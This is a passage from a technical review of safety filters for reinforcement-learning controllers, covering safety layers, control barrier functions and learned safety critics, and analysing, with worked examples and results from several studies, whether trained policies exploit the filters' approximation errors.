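The ball tasks largely avoid this problem because the action sets the velocity directly. In the spaceship tasks, the margin has to cover the ship's drift. A ship approaching a wall at 0.5 units per second drifts 0.05 units in a tenth of a second, which is as large as the margin. Looking only one step ahead also makes the correction come too late. If the ship has a mass of 1, a thrust of 1 held for a tenth of a second moves it by only 0.005 units, so cancelling a predicted overshoot of 0.05 would take a thrust of 10. The spaceship's thrust cannot exceed 1, but the correction formula does not include that limit. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more, so training favours higher speeds, which also increase the permissive error, until crashes lose more reward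 than the earlier arrival gains.

Correcting for only one limit causes a different error near corners. Suppose a robot approaches two perpendicular walls, and the filter caps its speed toward each at 0.5 m/s. If the policy proposes 2 m/s toward the first wall and 1 m/s toward the second, the overshoots are 1.5 and 0.5 m/s. The layer corrects only the larger overshoot and returns 0.5 and 1, while an exact projection would return 0.5 for both. The policy can increase the error in the same state by proposing 10 and 9, for which the layer returns 0.5 and 9. The policy can therefore move the filtered action across a boundary by changing its proposal, which, as shown earlier, is impossible with an exact projection. The gradient of the score with respect to the second speed also reaches the policy in full.

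Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners in their tests. They also suggest combining several limits into one by tracking only the smallest distance to any wall. This gave similar results in a preliminary trial on the simplest task.

They also found that the network predicted more accurately when they held one random action through each training episode than when they drew a new one at every step, but the resulting filter worked less well. Thind and colleagues' results, described earlier, also suggest that accuracy on the fitting data is a poor guide to accuracy at the actions an optimizer selects.

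### Violation rates in a later benchmark

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) tested the safety layer on six other simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The filter received only a binary signal instead of a distance, and the signal was 1 after an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps for the safety layer and for TD3 without a filter.

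| Task | Safety layer, after training | No filter, after training | Safety layer, during training | No filter, during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 12.73 | 95.34 | 8.00 | 62.56 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 6.98 | 12.89 | 18.27 | 20.01 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 18.79 | 48.40 | 39.44 | 42.22 |
| Point robot avoiding hazards | 5.17 | 5.41 | 5.79 | 12.80 |
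| Robot arm pushing a cube | 6.28 | 12.56 | 12.89 | 12.35 |
| Driving in traffic | 2.59 | 3.81 | 3.96 | 6.22 |

Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the linear approximation and the layer's one-step horizon. Their method, which estimates later costs and also penalizes them in training, reduced the rate on the speed-limit task to 0.63%.

The binary signal probably made the linear model much worse. Suppose the current state is safe, the action u is a single number between −1 and 1, and the next step is unsafe if u exceeds some threshold s. Fitting a line through zero to uniformly random actions gives a slope of

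a = E[u · 1(u > s)]/E[u²] = 0.75(1 − s²).

The filter in this benchmark permits an action u if au ≤ 0.1, where a is the fitted slope. At s = 0.5, the slope is 0.56, so the filter permits actions only up to about 0.18, which is too cautious. At s = 0.95, the slope is 0.07, so the filter permits every action, including the unsafe ones above 0.95. Only 2.5% of random actions are unsafe in this state, so they hardly affect the fit. But if a larger u earns more reward, the policy will learn to propose u = 1, and every action it takes in this state will be unsafe.

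The benchmark allows a rough comparison of violation rates during and after training. On five of the six tasks, the filtered policy's rate was lower after training than during it. On the speed-limit task, its rate after training was 1.6 times its average during training. Exploitation could produce that increase, but the unfiltered policy's rate also rose, by a factor of 1.5. A simpler explanation for both increases is that an untrained robot cannot run fast enough to break the limit.

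For the point robot, filtered runs had 55% fewer violations than unfiltered runs during training but only 4% fewer afterwards. For the quadrotor, the reduction grew from 7% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the filter's approximation error or train through a more accurate filter, so the table can't separate exploitation from ordinary filter error.

### Barrier functions and the time step

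Barrier-function filters, such as the one in the cruise-control example, use a model of the motion, so they account for the drift that the safety layer omits. Suppose the state changes at the rate

ẋ = F(x, u) = f(x) + B(x)u,

where a dot means the rate of change over time. Engineers call such a system *affine in the control*, because the action enters only through the linear term B(x)u. By the chain rule, the safety margin h changes at the rate

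ḣ = ∇hᵀf + ∇hᵀBu,

and the filter requires ḣ + αh ≥ 0. This condition is exactly linear in u, so the filter makes no linearization error. If it holds at every moment, h can never fall below h(0)exp(−αt), and a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

Sometimes the action does not appear in ḣ. For example, if h is the distance from an obstacle and the action is an acceleration, the action appears only in the second derivative, ḧ. Designers then apply the condition twice. They define ψ = ḣ + p₁h, with a positive coefficient p₁, and require ψ̇ + p₂ψ ≥ 0. This makes the system slow down well before it reaches the obstacle, which a one-step prediction cannot do.

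A computer, however, solves the filter's problem only every Δt seconds and holds the action in between. By Taylor's theorem, the margin at the end of the step is

h(t + Δt) = h + ḣΔt + ½ḧΔt²,

where h and ḣ are the values at the start of the step and ḧ is the value at some moment during it. The filter accounts for the first two terms, so its prediction is off by ½ḧΔt². While the action stays fixed,

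ḧ = Fᵀ(∇²h)F + ∇hᵀ(∂F/∂x)F,

and F contains u. This expression can include squares and products of the action variables, so the constraint over a whole step may be curved even though the constraint at each instant is linear.

To find the gap, call an action safe if h is not negative at the end of the step, so g = −h(t + Δt). Multiplying the filter's condition by −Δt gives ĝ = −Δt(ḣ + αh), and subtracting g leaves

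e = (1 − αΔt)h + ½ḧΔt².

The first term is the safety margin that remains because the filter lets h fall by at most a fraction αΔt of its current value per step. The second term is the error from holding the action constant during the step. The gap becomes permissive when ḧ is negative and large enough in magnitude to use up the margin.

### How speed enlarges the error

Suppose a robot must stay within 1 m of a central point, and the action u sets its velocity directly. With h = 1 − ‖x‖², the second derivative of h is −2‖u‖², so holding the action for one time step Δt leaves h lower than the linear prediction by ‖u‖²Δt². Suppose the robot is 0.9 m from the centre, where h is 0.19. With α = 5 per second and a time step of 0.1 s, the filter caps the outward speed at 0.53 m/s but passes any sideways speed unchanged.

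If the robot moves outward at the cap with no sideways speed, it ends the step with h = 0.092. Adding a sideways speed of 2 m/s lowers the final h to 0.052, and 4 m/s lowers it to −0.068, which puts the robot 3 cm outside the boundary. With a time step of 0.02 s, the same action leaves h at 0.165, so the robot is still safe after one step.

The errors accumulate over many steps, however. If the policy keeps pushing outward while circling, each step changes the margin according to

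h_next = (1 − αΔt)h − ‖u‖²Δt².

If αΔt is less than 1, h settles at −‖u‖²Δt/α, so an error of order Δt² per step produces a lasting violation of order Δt. At 4 m/s with the shorter time step, h settles at −0.064, and the robot is again about 3 cm outside. Doubling the speed quadruples the violation in h and puts the robot about 12 cm outside.

High speed alone is not exploitation, because if the objective rewards only speed, a policy trained through an accurate filter would also drive fast, and the approximate filter would make the same permissive error with either policy. But suppose a wider circle also earns more reward, as in the circle tasks on which Achiam and colleagues tested CPO. Driving faster behind the approximate filter then lets the policy reach a radius that an accurate filter would not allow, so the error itself increases the reward during training.

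The shape of the safe set determines the direction of the error. If the robot must instead stay outside a round obstacle, h = ‖x‖² − 1 and its second derivative is +2‖u‖². Holding the action constant between filter updates then makes the filter conservative, and if αΔt is at most 1, the robot stays safe at any speed, including between updates.

### Trainable coefficients

An outer optimizer that can adjust α affects the gap directly, because

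∂e/∂α = −hΔt.

Where the constraint binds inside the safe set, the envelope formula predicts that the outer optimizer will increase α. In continuous time this is harmless, because any positive α keeps h from becoming negative. With a finite time step, the reserve (1 − αΔt)h falls to zero at α = 1/Δt and is negative for larger α. For example, α = 12 satisfies the continuous-time theorem, but with a step of 0.1 s, a filter at h = 0.19 permits actions that it predicts will lead to h = −0.038, before any error from curvature.

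A larger α can also reduce violations. It lets the robot approach the boundary faster, but it brings the robot back faster after a violation. In the circling example, raising α from 5 to 10 halves the lasting violation.

In BarrierNet, Xiao and colleagues use a network to compute the coefficients from observations. They prove that the system remains safe for any network weights, as long as the coefficients are positive and change at a bounded rate. The proof is for continuous time, but the layer runs at discrete times, and they acknowledge that violations can occur in between.

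Xiao and colleagues tested BarrierNet on traffic merging, where a vehicle had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. They trained it to imitate either an optimal controller, which drove at exactly that limit after about six seconds, or a more cautious controller, which never reached it. They evaluated ten trained models for each. The models that imitated the optimal controller could fall slightly below 1.8 seconds, while those that imitated the cautious one never did. They therefore advise against collecting training data at the safety limit.

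The filter design was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the outer objective. This agrees with the prediction that errors matter only where the constraint binds. But it doesn't show that training enlarged the error, because any controller that drives at the limit would encounter it. Xiao and colleagues did not compare violations before and after training. The coefficient also fell when the constraint became active, which makes the filter stricter. This could happen because the objective rewarded similarity to the teacher rather than speed.

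A second approximation appears in their robot-navigation tests, where the action affects only ḧ. If p₁ changes over time, applying the barrier condition twice gives

ḧ + (p₁ + p₂)ḣ + (ṗ₁ + p₁p₂)h ≥ 0.

Xiao and colleagues set ṗ₁ to zero, although the network changes p₁ as the robot moves. If p₁ is falling, the omitted term ṗ₁h is negative, and the filter permits actions that violate the theorem's condition. For example, if p₁ falls by 0.5 per second and h is 4, the filter allows ḧ to be 2 lower than the theorem requires. The size of this error depends on how the trained network varies p₁, and a shorter time step does not remove it. In the tests, the robot still avoided obstacles, including some larger than the one used in training.

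*Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this second problem. Its network chooses the coefficients from the obstacle's shape and the vehicle's starting state, so they stay constant during each drive. A lower bound that depends on the starting state preserves the continuous-time guarantee. The design has no upper bound, so the coefficients may be too large for the time step.

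During training, they also include a slack variable, which an outer optimizer could learn to depend on. They therefore penalize slack in the outer objective and remove the variable before testing.

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the outer objective doesn't always favour the loosest filter. Their loss was the squared distance from a goal, summed over the drive. In one test on a vehicle with a long delay between action and movement, the learned coefficients gave a loss of 33.90. Tripling them raised the loss to 65.90, and halving them raised it to 37.85. Over 200 trials with two obstacles, the learned coefficients gave an average loss of 40.6, compared with 62.3 for random coefficients that also met the lower bounds. The random coefficients could have served as a baseline for safety too, but Ma and colleagues compared only the losses and reported no violation rates.

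### Policies trained through a barrier filter

In the next group of studies, training adjusts the policy behind the filter. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, compare the usual projection with a *gauge map*, which stretches a simple box onto the permitted set. The network outputs a point v in the box, with each coordinate between −1 and 1. The map sends the centre of the box to a point inside the permitted set, and the faces of the box to the set's boundary. Let Q be the permitted set, shifted so that the chosen interior point lies at zero, and let γ(v) be the factor by which Q must grow or shrink for v to lie on its boundary. The map is then

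G(v) = (‖v‖∞/γ(v)) v,

where ‖v‖∞ is the largest coordinate of v in absolute value. Adding the interior point back gives the action.

With one action variable, permitted values from l to b, and the midpoint as the interior point, this becomes

u = (l + b)/2 + v(b − l)/2.

If the permitted accelerations run from l = −1 to b = 0.4, the gauge map turns a network output of v = 0.5 into an action of 0.05. The derivative of the action with respect to v is (b − l)/2, so the gradient does not vanish at the boundary, unlike with a projection. The derivative with respect to the limit b is (1 + v)/2, so an error in the limit shifts nearly every action, including those well inside the permitted set. Both filters permit the same actions, so the gauge map does not change the gap for any given action.

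Yang and colleagues tested both on cruise control. The barrier was h = D − 1.8v, where D is the distance between the vehicles and v is the follower's speed. The follower's target speed was 30 m/s, but the lead vehicle drove at 16 m/s, so the objective pushed against the barrier for most of the drive. The table gives average costs from five random starting states.

| Controller | Cost | Safe |
|---|---|---|
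| Network trained with a safety penalty, no filter | 640.3 | No |
| The same network with a projection added afterwards | 818.2 | Yes |
| Network trained through the projection | 258.3 | Yes |
| Network trained through the gauge map | 270.9 | Yes |
| Predictive controller that plans ahead | 269.3 | Yes |

Training through the projection reduced the cost by 68% compared with adding the projection afterwards. Exploitation of the time step is unlikely to explain this. In their model, the follower's acceleration is 2.5u − 0.1v, with u between −1 and 1. While u stays fixed,

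ḧ = −0.82 × acceleration.

Yang and colleagues trained with a time step of 0.1 s, so even at the maximum acceleration of 2.5 m/s², holding the action lowers the gap by only about 1 cm. At a steady speed the error is zero. The required distance at 16 m/s is 28.8 m, so a 1 cm error could hardly affect the cost. They compared the safety of networks trained with and without the filter but did not measure how training changed the gap.

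Li and colleagues trained policies for systems ranging from 4 state variables and 2 controls to 1,200 state variables and 400 controls. Each simulated trajectory lasted 10 seconds, with a time step of 0.2 seconds. They plotted the lowest barrier value along trajectories of the trained policies, and it stayed above zero in all six tests.

These policies could gain little by exploiting the error from the time step. In the test with 50 simple vehicles, the action sets the velocity directly and the vehicles avoid round obstacles, so holding the action through each step makes the filter conservative. With steps of 0.2 s, the gap stays positive in that test for any α up to 5 per second. The objective also penalized control effort, which in that test depends on velocity, so training favoured slower movement.

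Their convergence proof does not exclude exploitation either. It shows that *gradient flow*, an idealized form of training with infinitely small updates, comes arbitrarily close to a stationary point of the cost, but the policy can still benefit from the filter's errors at such a point. The proof also assumes that the normals of the filter's limits are linearly independent in every state, that states and parameters stay within bounded sets, and that the approximate gradients are well conditioned and do not vary too much between starting states. The first assumption fails in some of their tests. Six vehicles and three obstacles give 18 limits but only 12 controls, and 18 vectors in 12 dimensions cannot be linearly independent.

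Li and colleagues reported barrier values only for trained policies. We can't tell from a positive value after training whether the optimizer learned to exploit the filter's approximation error, because the untrained policy may have kept a larger margin. For example, training could increase speed and reduce the lowest barrier value from 0.5 to 0.01 without causing any violations. A longer time step or a faster vehicle could then make the same policy's error large enough to cause a violation.

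Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, train a controller and its filter together. They want to prevent a different failure, in which the filter stops a robot at the edge of an obstacle and the robot never reaches its goal. The controller is linear, u⁰ = −Kx, and training adjusts the gain K, the coefficient α and a matrix R that sets the direction of the correction. If the filter is active, it returns

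u* = u⁰ + sR∇h,

where s is just large enough to satisfy the barrier condition. With R equal to the identity matrix, the correction points straight away from the boundary. Other choices add sideways movement, which can carry the robot around the obstacle.

This freedom matters for safety when the safe set is the inside of a disk, because sideways speed then produces permissive error. Their cost function is the squared distance from the goal and does not penalize control effort, so training does not directly discourage high speeds. Training also keeps α above a small positive number but sets no upper bound. They used a time step of 0.02 s and started with α = 5, so the reserve in the gap would disappear only if α rose above 50. They do not report the trained value of α.

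Their training method requires the estimated gradient to be within a fixed error of the true one, the cost and the parameter constraints to be smooth, and the update steps to be small enough. If training starts from a controller that is stable without the filter, they prove that every later controller is stable too. They also prove that the size of the smallest update is bounded in proportion to the gradient error, so when that error is small, the parameters are near a stationary point at some point in training. The proof shows that the parameters stay within their constraints, but those constraints do not cover how h behaves over a finite time step.

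Chen and colleagues tested the method on a robot inside a disk, a robot avoiding one round obstacle, and a robot among five elliptical obstacles in a rectangular workspace. In every test, some trajectories got stuck at the boundary before training, but all the plotted trajectories reached the goal and stayed in the safe set after training.

For the third test, they merged all the limits into one smooth barrier,

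h = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(−βhⱼ),

which avoids the safety layer's problem with corners. This value is never higher than the smallest hⱼ and at most (log M)/β lower, where M is the number of limits, so merging shrinks the safe set. With β = 5 and nine limits (five obstacles and four sides of the workspace), the merged barrier is at most 0.44 too low. That caution also provides a reserve against errors from the time step.

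Chen and colleagues compared trajectories before and after training, which the other barrier studies did not do. But they did not count violations or report the lowest barrier values, and an error of a few centimetres would be hard to see in a plot of whole trajectories. They also trained α, R and K together, so the comparison cannot show whether a looser filter or a faster robot caused any change in the gap.

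## Filters that rely on a learned safety critic

A barrier filter needs a formula for the safety margin and a model of the motion. Designers of legged robots often have neither, because nobody can write down the set of postures from which a robot will fall. They can instead train a network, called a safety critic, on recorded trajectories to predict later violations. The filter then permits an action if the critic's score for it is good enough. All of the filter's information about the constraint comes from the recorded trajectories, and the policy helps determine which trajectories are recorded.

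### Learning danger from past trajectories

*FAITH*'s simplest test is a cart that must stay within 1 m of the centre of a track and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². Whether the cart is safe depends on its velocity as well as its position. At p = 0.7 m, moving outward at v = 1 m/s, it needs v²/2 = 0.5 m to stop, so it will reach 1.2 m even if it brakes as hard as it can. The critic has to learn the largest future violation under the best braking, which here is p + v²/2 − 1 = 0.2 m.

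*FAITH* learns this quantity without equations of motion. Let h(x) be the current violation, negative while the cart is inside its limits. The worst violation from now on is either the current one or the worst one after the next step, so the ideal critic satisfies

Q(x, u) = max{h(x), min over u′ of Q(x′, u′)},

where x′ is the next state. Each recorded transition supplies x, u and x′, and a second network, the backup actor, proposes the u′ with the lowest predicted harm. Training moves Q toward the right-hand side.

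To make this procedure stable, the method discounts the future and uses the target

(1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), Q(x′, u′)}.

Discounting can only lower the estimate, because the current violation is never larger than the worst one to come. This makes the critic permissive even if the network fits its targets perfectly. Suppose h is −0.5 for the next 50 steps and then jumps to 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is −0.5 + 0.6 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about −0.14, so the state counts as safe. A safety margin on the score can offset this bias.

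A further error arises when the policy moves to states outside the critic's training data. Suppose an early policy drives the cart at up to 0.5 m/s, and the critic fits a straight line to the stopping distances at those speeds. The best line is about 0.25v − 0.02, which is never more than about 2 cm off in that range. If a later policy drives at 1 m/s, the same line predicts a stopping distance of 0.23 m instead of 0.5 m, so the gap is −0.27 m. The critic then classifies the cart at 0.7 m as safe, although it will overshoot the limit by 20 cm.

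As with the circling robot earlier, the higher speed counts as exploitation only if its advantage comes from the filter's error, here the underestimated stopping distance.

A neural network critic can overestimate or underestimate danger outside its training data. Where it overestimates danger, the filter keeps the policy out, so no new data are collected to correct the error. Where it underestimates danger, the policy can enter, and if it earns more reward there, training will make it return more often. The resulting violations can correct the critic if it is still learning, but if it is frozen, the error remains and the policy can keep exploiting it.

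Even a large data set may lack the actions that a safety critic will later have to evaluate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic trained on data from a cautious safety policy, which may never grasp a bag it is supposed to handle. In use, the critic must score the actions of a task policy that drags the bag along a table, and its training data probably contain no such actions.

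*Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* analyses a filter with a learned barrier function and proves that the safe set is stable with respect to approximation errors. Roughly, if the errors are small, any excursions from the safe set are also small, and the system recovers from them. This gives some reassurance about small errors, but the result takes the size of the error as given. If training moves the policy to states where the errors are larger, the result allows larger excursions.

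### A critic that learns alongside the policy

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a critic and a policy together for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot walks with the filter active, and they label each recorded moment 1 if no fall or other terminal event occurs within the next H steps, and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to predict the probability that the label is 1. The weight of an unsafe label is multiplied by 0.95 for each step before the fall, because the link between a state and a distant fall is less certain. Of the horizons they compared, 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. With 50 steps, the filter tended to become too cautious.

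These labels record what happened under the current policy and filter, whereas the critic in *FAITH* estimates the best outcome that any later actions could achieve. If the policy loses its ability to recover from a stumble, a state that used to be safe becomes unsafe, but the old labels still mark it as safe. The filter can also affect its own training data, because when it rescues the robot from a stumble, the moments before the rescue receive safe labels. A critic that learns from them may rate the stumble as harmless, which would make the filter wait longer before intervening in a similar stumble.

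As the policy improves, falls become rare, and a critic trained mostly on recent data may forget what leads to them. Ju and colleagues therefore keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw 80% of each training batch from the unsafe one.

They also train five critics and average the two lowest predictions (the lowest 40%). If the five predicted probabilities of staying safe are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, this pessimistic average is 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.74. This guards against errors on which the critics disagree, but it does little if all five extrapolate in the same wrong direction, as five straight-line fits to the slow cart's data would.

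The filter then requires the safety score after the next step to be at least halfway between its current value and a threshold of 0.5. From a score of 0.9, for example, it may fall to 0.7 but no lower. To turn this into a linear constraint on the action, the filter replaces the critic with its tangent at the proposed action u⁰. The constraint becomes aᵀu ≥ c, where a is the gradient of the score with respect to the action, and the filter returns

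u* = u⁰ + a · max(0, c − aᵀu⁰)/(‖a‖² + σ²/λ).

Without the term σ²/λ, this is the projection onto one active limit. The extra term comes from a slack variable that permits larger shortfalls when the critics disagree more. Here σ is the standard deviation of the five predictions, and λ, set to 1,000, penalizes slack. The pessimistic average makes the filter stricter when the critics disagree, and the slack works against this. The slack has little effect if the action strongly influences the score. With σ = 0.2, the filter leaves 0.4% of the shortfall uncorrected when ‖a‖ = 0.1, and 29% when ‖a‖ = 0.01. The filter is therefore most lenient in states where the critics disagree and small changes to the action barely affect their prediction, which may well be unfamiliar states.

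The choice of tangent point gives the policy a more direct way to influence the filter. With a fixed linear limit, changing the proposal cannot move the filtered action across the boundary. Here the boundary depends on the proposal. Suppose the score is 1 − u²/2 and must be at least 0.5, so that actions up to u = 1 are safe. The tangent at u⁰ permits

u ≤ (1 + (u⁰)²)/(2u⁰).

This is the formula from the earlier linearized-constraint example, with the policy's proposal in place of the adjustable tangent point θ. The filter turns a proposal of 1.2 into an action of 1.02, 2 into 1.25, and 3 into 1.67. If a larger u earns more reward, training favours extreme proposals, even in a fixed state and with a perfect critic. If the score curves the other way, the same linearization is conservative.

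### What the matching loss rewards

Ju and colleagues recognize that the linearization becomes less accurate as the filter's corrections grow. They add an *anticipation loss*, the squared distance between the policy's mean action and the filtered action, and backpropagate its gradient through the filter. The policy also learns from the rewards of filtered rollouts, but it does so using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does not need the filter's derivative.

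The loss favours agreement with the filter, even when the filter is wrong. It is zero for every proposal that the filter passes unchanged, so it does not discourage a policy from using a permissive error. But making the error larger does not reduce the loss further, whereas it can increase the reward. The loss gradient also treats the visited states as given, so it does not move the policy toward states where the critic is permissive.

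In the example with the tangent, the loss counteracts exploitation. For proposals above 1, it equals

(((u⁰)² − 1)/(2u⁰))²,

which is zero only at u⁰ = 1, where the tangent touches the curve at the true limit. If the reward is one point per unit of u, the loss needs a weight of at least 0.5 to hold the proposal there. With a smaller weight, training moves the proposal away from 1 and the violation grows. Ju and colleagues use a weight of 0.01, but PPO's rewards are on a different scale, so the two weights are not directly comparable.

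The task itself also limits what the policy can gain from the critic's mistakes, because a fall ends the episode and all further reward.

Ju and colleagues tested the critic on flat ground, where it had trained, and on uneven ground, with stronger pushes than in training. The critic missed 8.0% of unsafe episodes on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground, while an earlier type of fall predictor missed 16.8% and 24.8%. The accuracies they report for the critic, 62% and 58%, are too low to be consistent with these error rates, so the figures are more useful for comparison than as absolute rates. Permissive error did rise as the robot met unfamiliar states, but those states came from the terrain rather than from the policy's training.

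The robot stayed upright more often with the complete method than with PPO alone or PPO with a neural barrier filter, under both random action noise and pushes. Detecting exploitation would also require the critic's miss rate at successive stages of policy training, which Ju and colleagues do not report.

### Rollouts compared with learned values

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compares two filters for a simulated car, both based on the same kind of learned fallback policy and safety value. The value-based filter permits an action if the learned value is above a threshold. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and permits the action if the car comes safely to a near standstill. Since a stopped car stays safe, a successful simulation proves that the action is safe if the simulation is accurate.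 An error in the learned fallback policy can then only make the filter too cautious.

In one task, the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. Each method had five training runs per task, each lasting 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. The rollout-based filter had no violations in any run. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning or CPO. The paper plots their cumulative count without giving a number, and attributes them to errors in the neural approximation.

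The difference shows that the learned value was sometimes permissive, but a permissive filter can also let through unsafe actions from a random, untrained policy. The returns don't suggest that policies learned to exploit the learned value's errors. On the goal task, policies earned about the same return with both filters, and on the circle task, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more. Episodes also ended at the first violation, so a policy that took an unsafe shortcut lost all later reward.

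The experiment involved a small outer optimization of the filter itself, because the designers tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and chose those with the highest return and fewest violations. Counting true violations gave them a reason to reject very lax thresholds. The experiment did not compare the two trained policies behind the same value-based filter.

### Training a policy against a learned filter

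The cart task in *FAITH* is a harder test because the reward is highest 2 m from the centre, outside the 1 m limit. The policy receives only this reward and no penalty for leaving the safe set. The table shows the results for several filters. The safety rate covers only starting states from which the cart could stay inside its limits.

| Controller | Mean return | Safe episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
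| Optimal safe controller, from the equations | −219.37 | 100.00 |
| Policy trained through an exact barrier filter | −219.40 | 100.00 |
| *FAITH*, policy and filter trained together | −220.64 | 100.00 |
| New policy trained through *FAITH*'s frozen filter | −221.09 | 99.98 |
| *FAITH* with half the safety penalty | −220.45 | 99.99 |
| *FAITH* with a quarter of the safety penalty | −208.23 | 0.01 |
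| Policy trained through a barrier filter that ignores the acceleration limit | −187.46 | 0.00 |

By leaving the safe set in nearly every episode, the policies in the last two rows earned more than any safe controller could. These results show a clear reward for permissive error, but they don't separate exploitation from ordinary filter error. A policy trained through the exact filter would probably also keep proposing to accelerate outward, since that filter makes all forbidden proposals equivalent. It might leave the safe set just as often behind the lax filters, but nobody ran that comparison.

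The safety penalty matters because *FAITH*'s filter is a network that learns to minimize

‖u − u⁰‖² + λ max(0, Q(x, u) + δ),

where δ is a margin and λ is the penalty. Suppose the predicted harm falls by s for each unit of correction. A correction of size d costs d² and saves λsd, so the best correction is λs/2 unless a smaller one already reaches the safe set. If the proposal needs a larger correction, the filter stops short, and a more extreme proposal leads to a more extreme filtered action. The cart's action lies between −1 and 1, so no correction can exceed 2, and λ ≥ 4/s closes this loophole. A threshold of this kind may explain why safety collapsed between half and a quarter of the original penalty.

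The frozen filter offers the most direct evidence about exploitation. A new policy trained against it from scratch and had an incentive to leave the safe set, while the critic could not adapt. The safety rate was 99.98% and the return did not rise. On a second task, with a simulated car on a circular course, the new policy had no violations and a slightly lower return than the original (18.46 against 19.20). However, the filter had already trained alongside a policy with the same reward, so its data probably covered the states that this reward encourages a policy to visit. A new policy with a different reward would be a more demanding test.

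*FAITH* sometimes lets the backup actor take control during training so that the critic gets data the task policy would not produce. In an experiment without these data, average safety on the cart fell to 83.87%, with a standard deviation of 27.92 points over three runs. Two perfectly safe runs and one with a safety rate of about 52% would produce these figures. Average return also fell slightly, so gaps in the data could explain the drop in safety without the task policy having gained from the critic's errors.

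In the car task, the researchers also replaced the filter network with a numerical search, which tried 1,025 random actions and, from those the same critic rated as safe, chose the one closest to the proposed action. Safety fell from 100% to 96.88%. The search may have selected actions that the critic wrongly rated as safe, much as an optimizer exploits errors in a learned constraint. Alternatively, the policy may have done worse because it was trained with the network rather than the search.

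Training through the filter made *FAITH* safer overall. When the policy trained without experiencing the filter's corrections, returns fell and safety dropped to 97.52% on the cart and 98.44% on the car. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk without entering protected areas, the full method was safe in 99.95% of episodes, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return.

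For the cart and the car, the researchers trained three runs per method and chose the safest of three late checkpoints from each. This selection could hide a policy that had begun to exploit the critic near the end of training. *FAITH* also has no formal safety guarantee, because of its discounting, finite penalty and learning errors.

### Learning to cooperate with a filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* tests a safety filter in a game between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's touchdown line, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. The designers first train a safety critic and fallback policy against a worst-case opponent, then freeze the filter and train the task policies through it for 5,000 iterations.

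The experiment compared a policy trained through the filter with four policies that were trained without it, using different safety penalties and cost limits, and had the same filter added afterwards. The policy trained through the filter won 76.5% of its games, compared with 40.5% to 53.5% for the others. It avoided violations in 90.0% of games, compared with 84.3% to 91.5% for the others. In a version with separate attacking and defending roles, its safe rate was 87.9%, compared with 69.1% to 76.6% for the others.

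The paper describes this as learning to cooperate with the filter, because the policy finds tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. The policy violated the rules no more often than policies that never trained with the filter. It should have violated them more often if it had avoided corrections by seeking out states where the critic is too lenient. The comparison ran every policy with the same approximate filter, as the test for exploitation requires, but the other policies had trained with no filter instead of an accurate one.

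The rules also discouraged exploitation, because a violation lost the game. The result might differ in a task where violations bring a gain and no immediate loss. The remaining violations, in about 10% of games, could come from errors in the critic or from reckless opponents, some of which played without a filter. On a real robot against a human, the policy avoided violations in eight of ten attacking trials and nine of ten defending trials, a small sample. The paper's theory assumes perfect filters and leaves approximate ones as an open problem.

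Another way to use an approximate filter is to learn from its corrections and then remove it. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, train a network to imitate an expert racing driver in simulation. After each imitation step, they take up to eight safety steps, which move the network's actions toward the filter's corrected ones. The filter, which does not use a learned critic, tries 57 actions and accepts each one if, in a 15-step prediction, the car could then brake and return to the centre line without leaving the track.

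Cao and Borrelli tested the networks without the filter. Networks trained by ordinary imitation committed violations in 55 of 360 episodes (15.3%), compared with 7 of 720 (1.0%) for those trained by the interleaved method. Lap times were nearly the same, at 5.144 and 5.139 seconds. Adding a safety penalty to the imitation loss gave a violation rate of 5.8% at the best penalty weight. The filter's corrections were therefore useful even though it only searched a limited set of actions. Cao and Borrelli also cite their earlier racing work, in which a learned approximation of the safe set supplied useful safety gradients.

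This design gives the optimizer little to exploit. Training rewards similarity to the expert and to the filter's corrections, so driving faster under a laxer filter does not raise the score. The filter is also absent from the final test, so its errors cannot let an unsafe action through there.

The improvement came mainly from the training data, not from the mechanism in Cao and Borrelli's convergence theory, whose conditions failed in the racing task. The filter corrected only 6% to 7.5% of the states in the safety steps, and most of the resulting changes affected actions that needed no correction. The imitation method collects new expert demonstrations in states that the network visits, and safer early driving changed those states. When Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by ordinary imitation on data from an interleaved run, 13 of 360 episodes had violations, compared with 110 when they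 used data from an ordinary run. A shift in visited states can therefore make a policy safer, as well as expose a critic's errors.

### Policies that exploit learned models

Model-based reinforcement learning provides stronger evidence that training steers a policy toward a learned component's errors. In this setting, the policy trains in a *world model*, a learned simulator, so that it needs less real experience. *RENEW* (2026) defines *model exploitation* as a policy finding transitions that the world model predicts wrongly and using them to earn high returns that do not carry over to the real environment.

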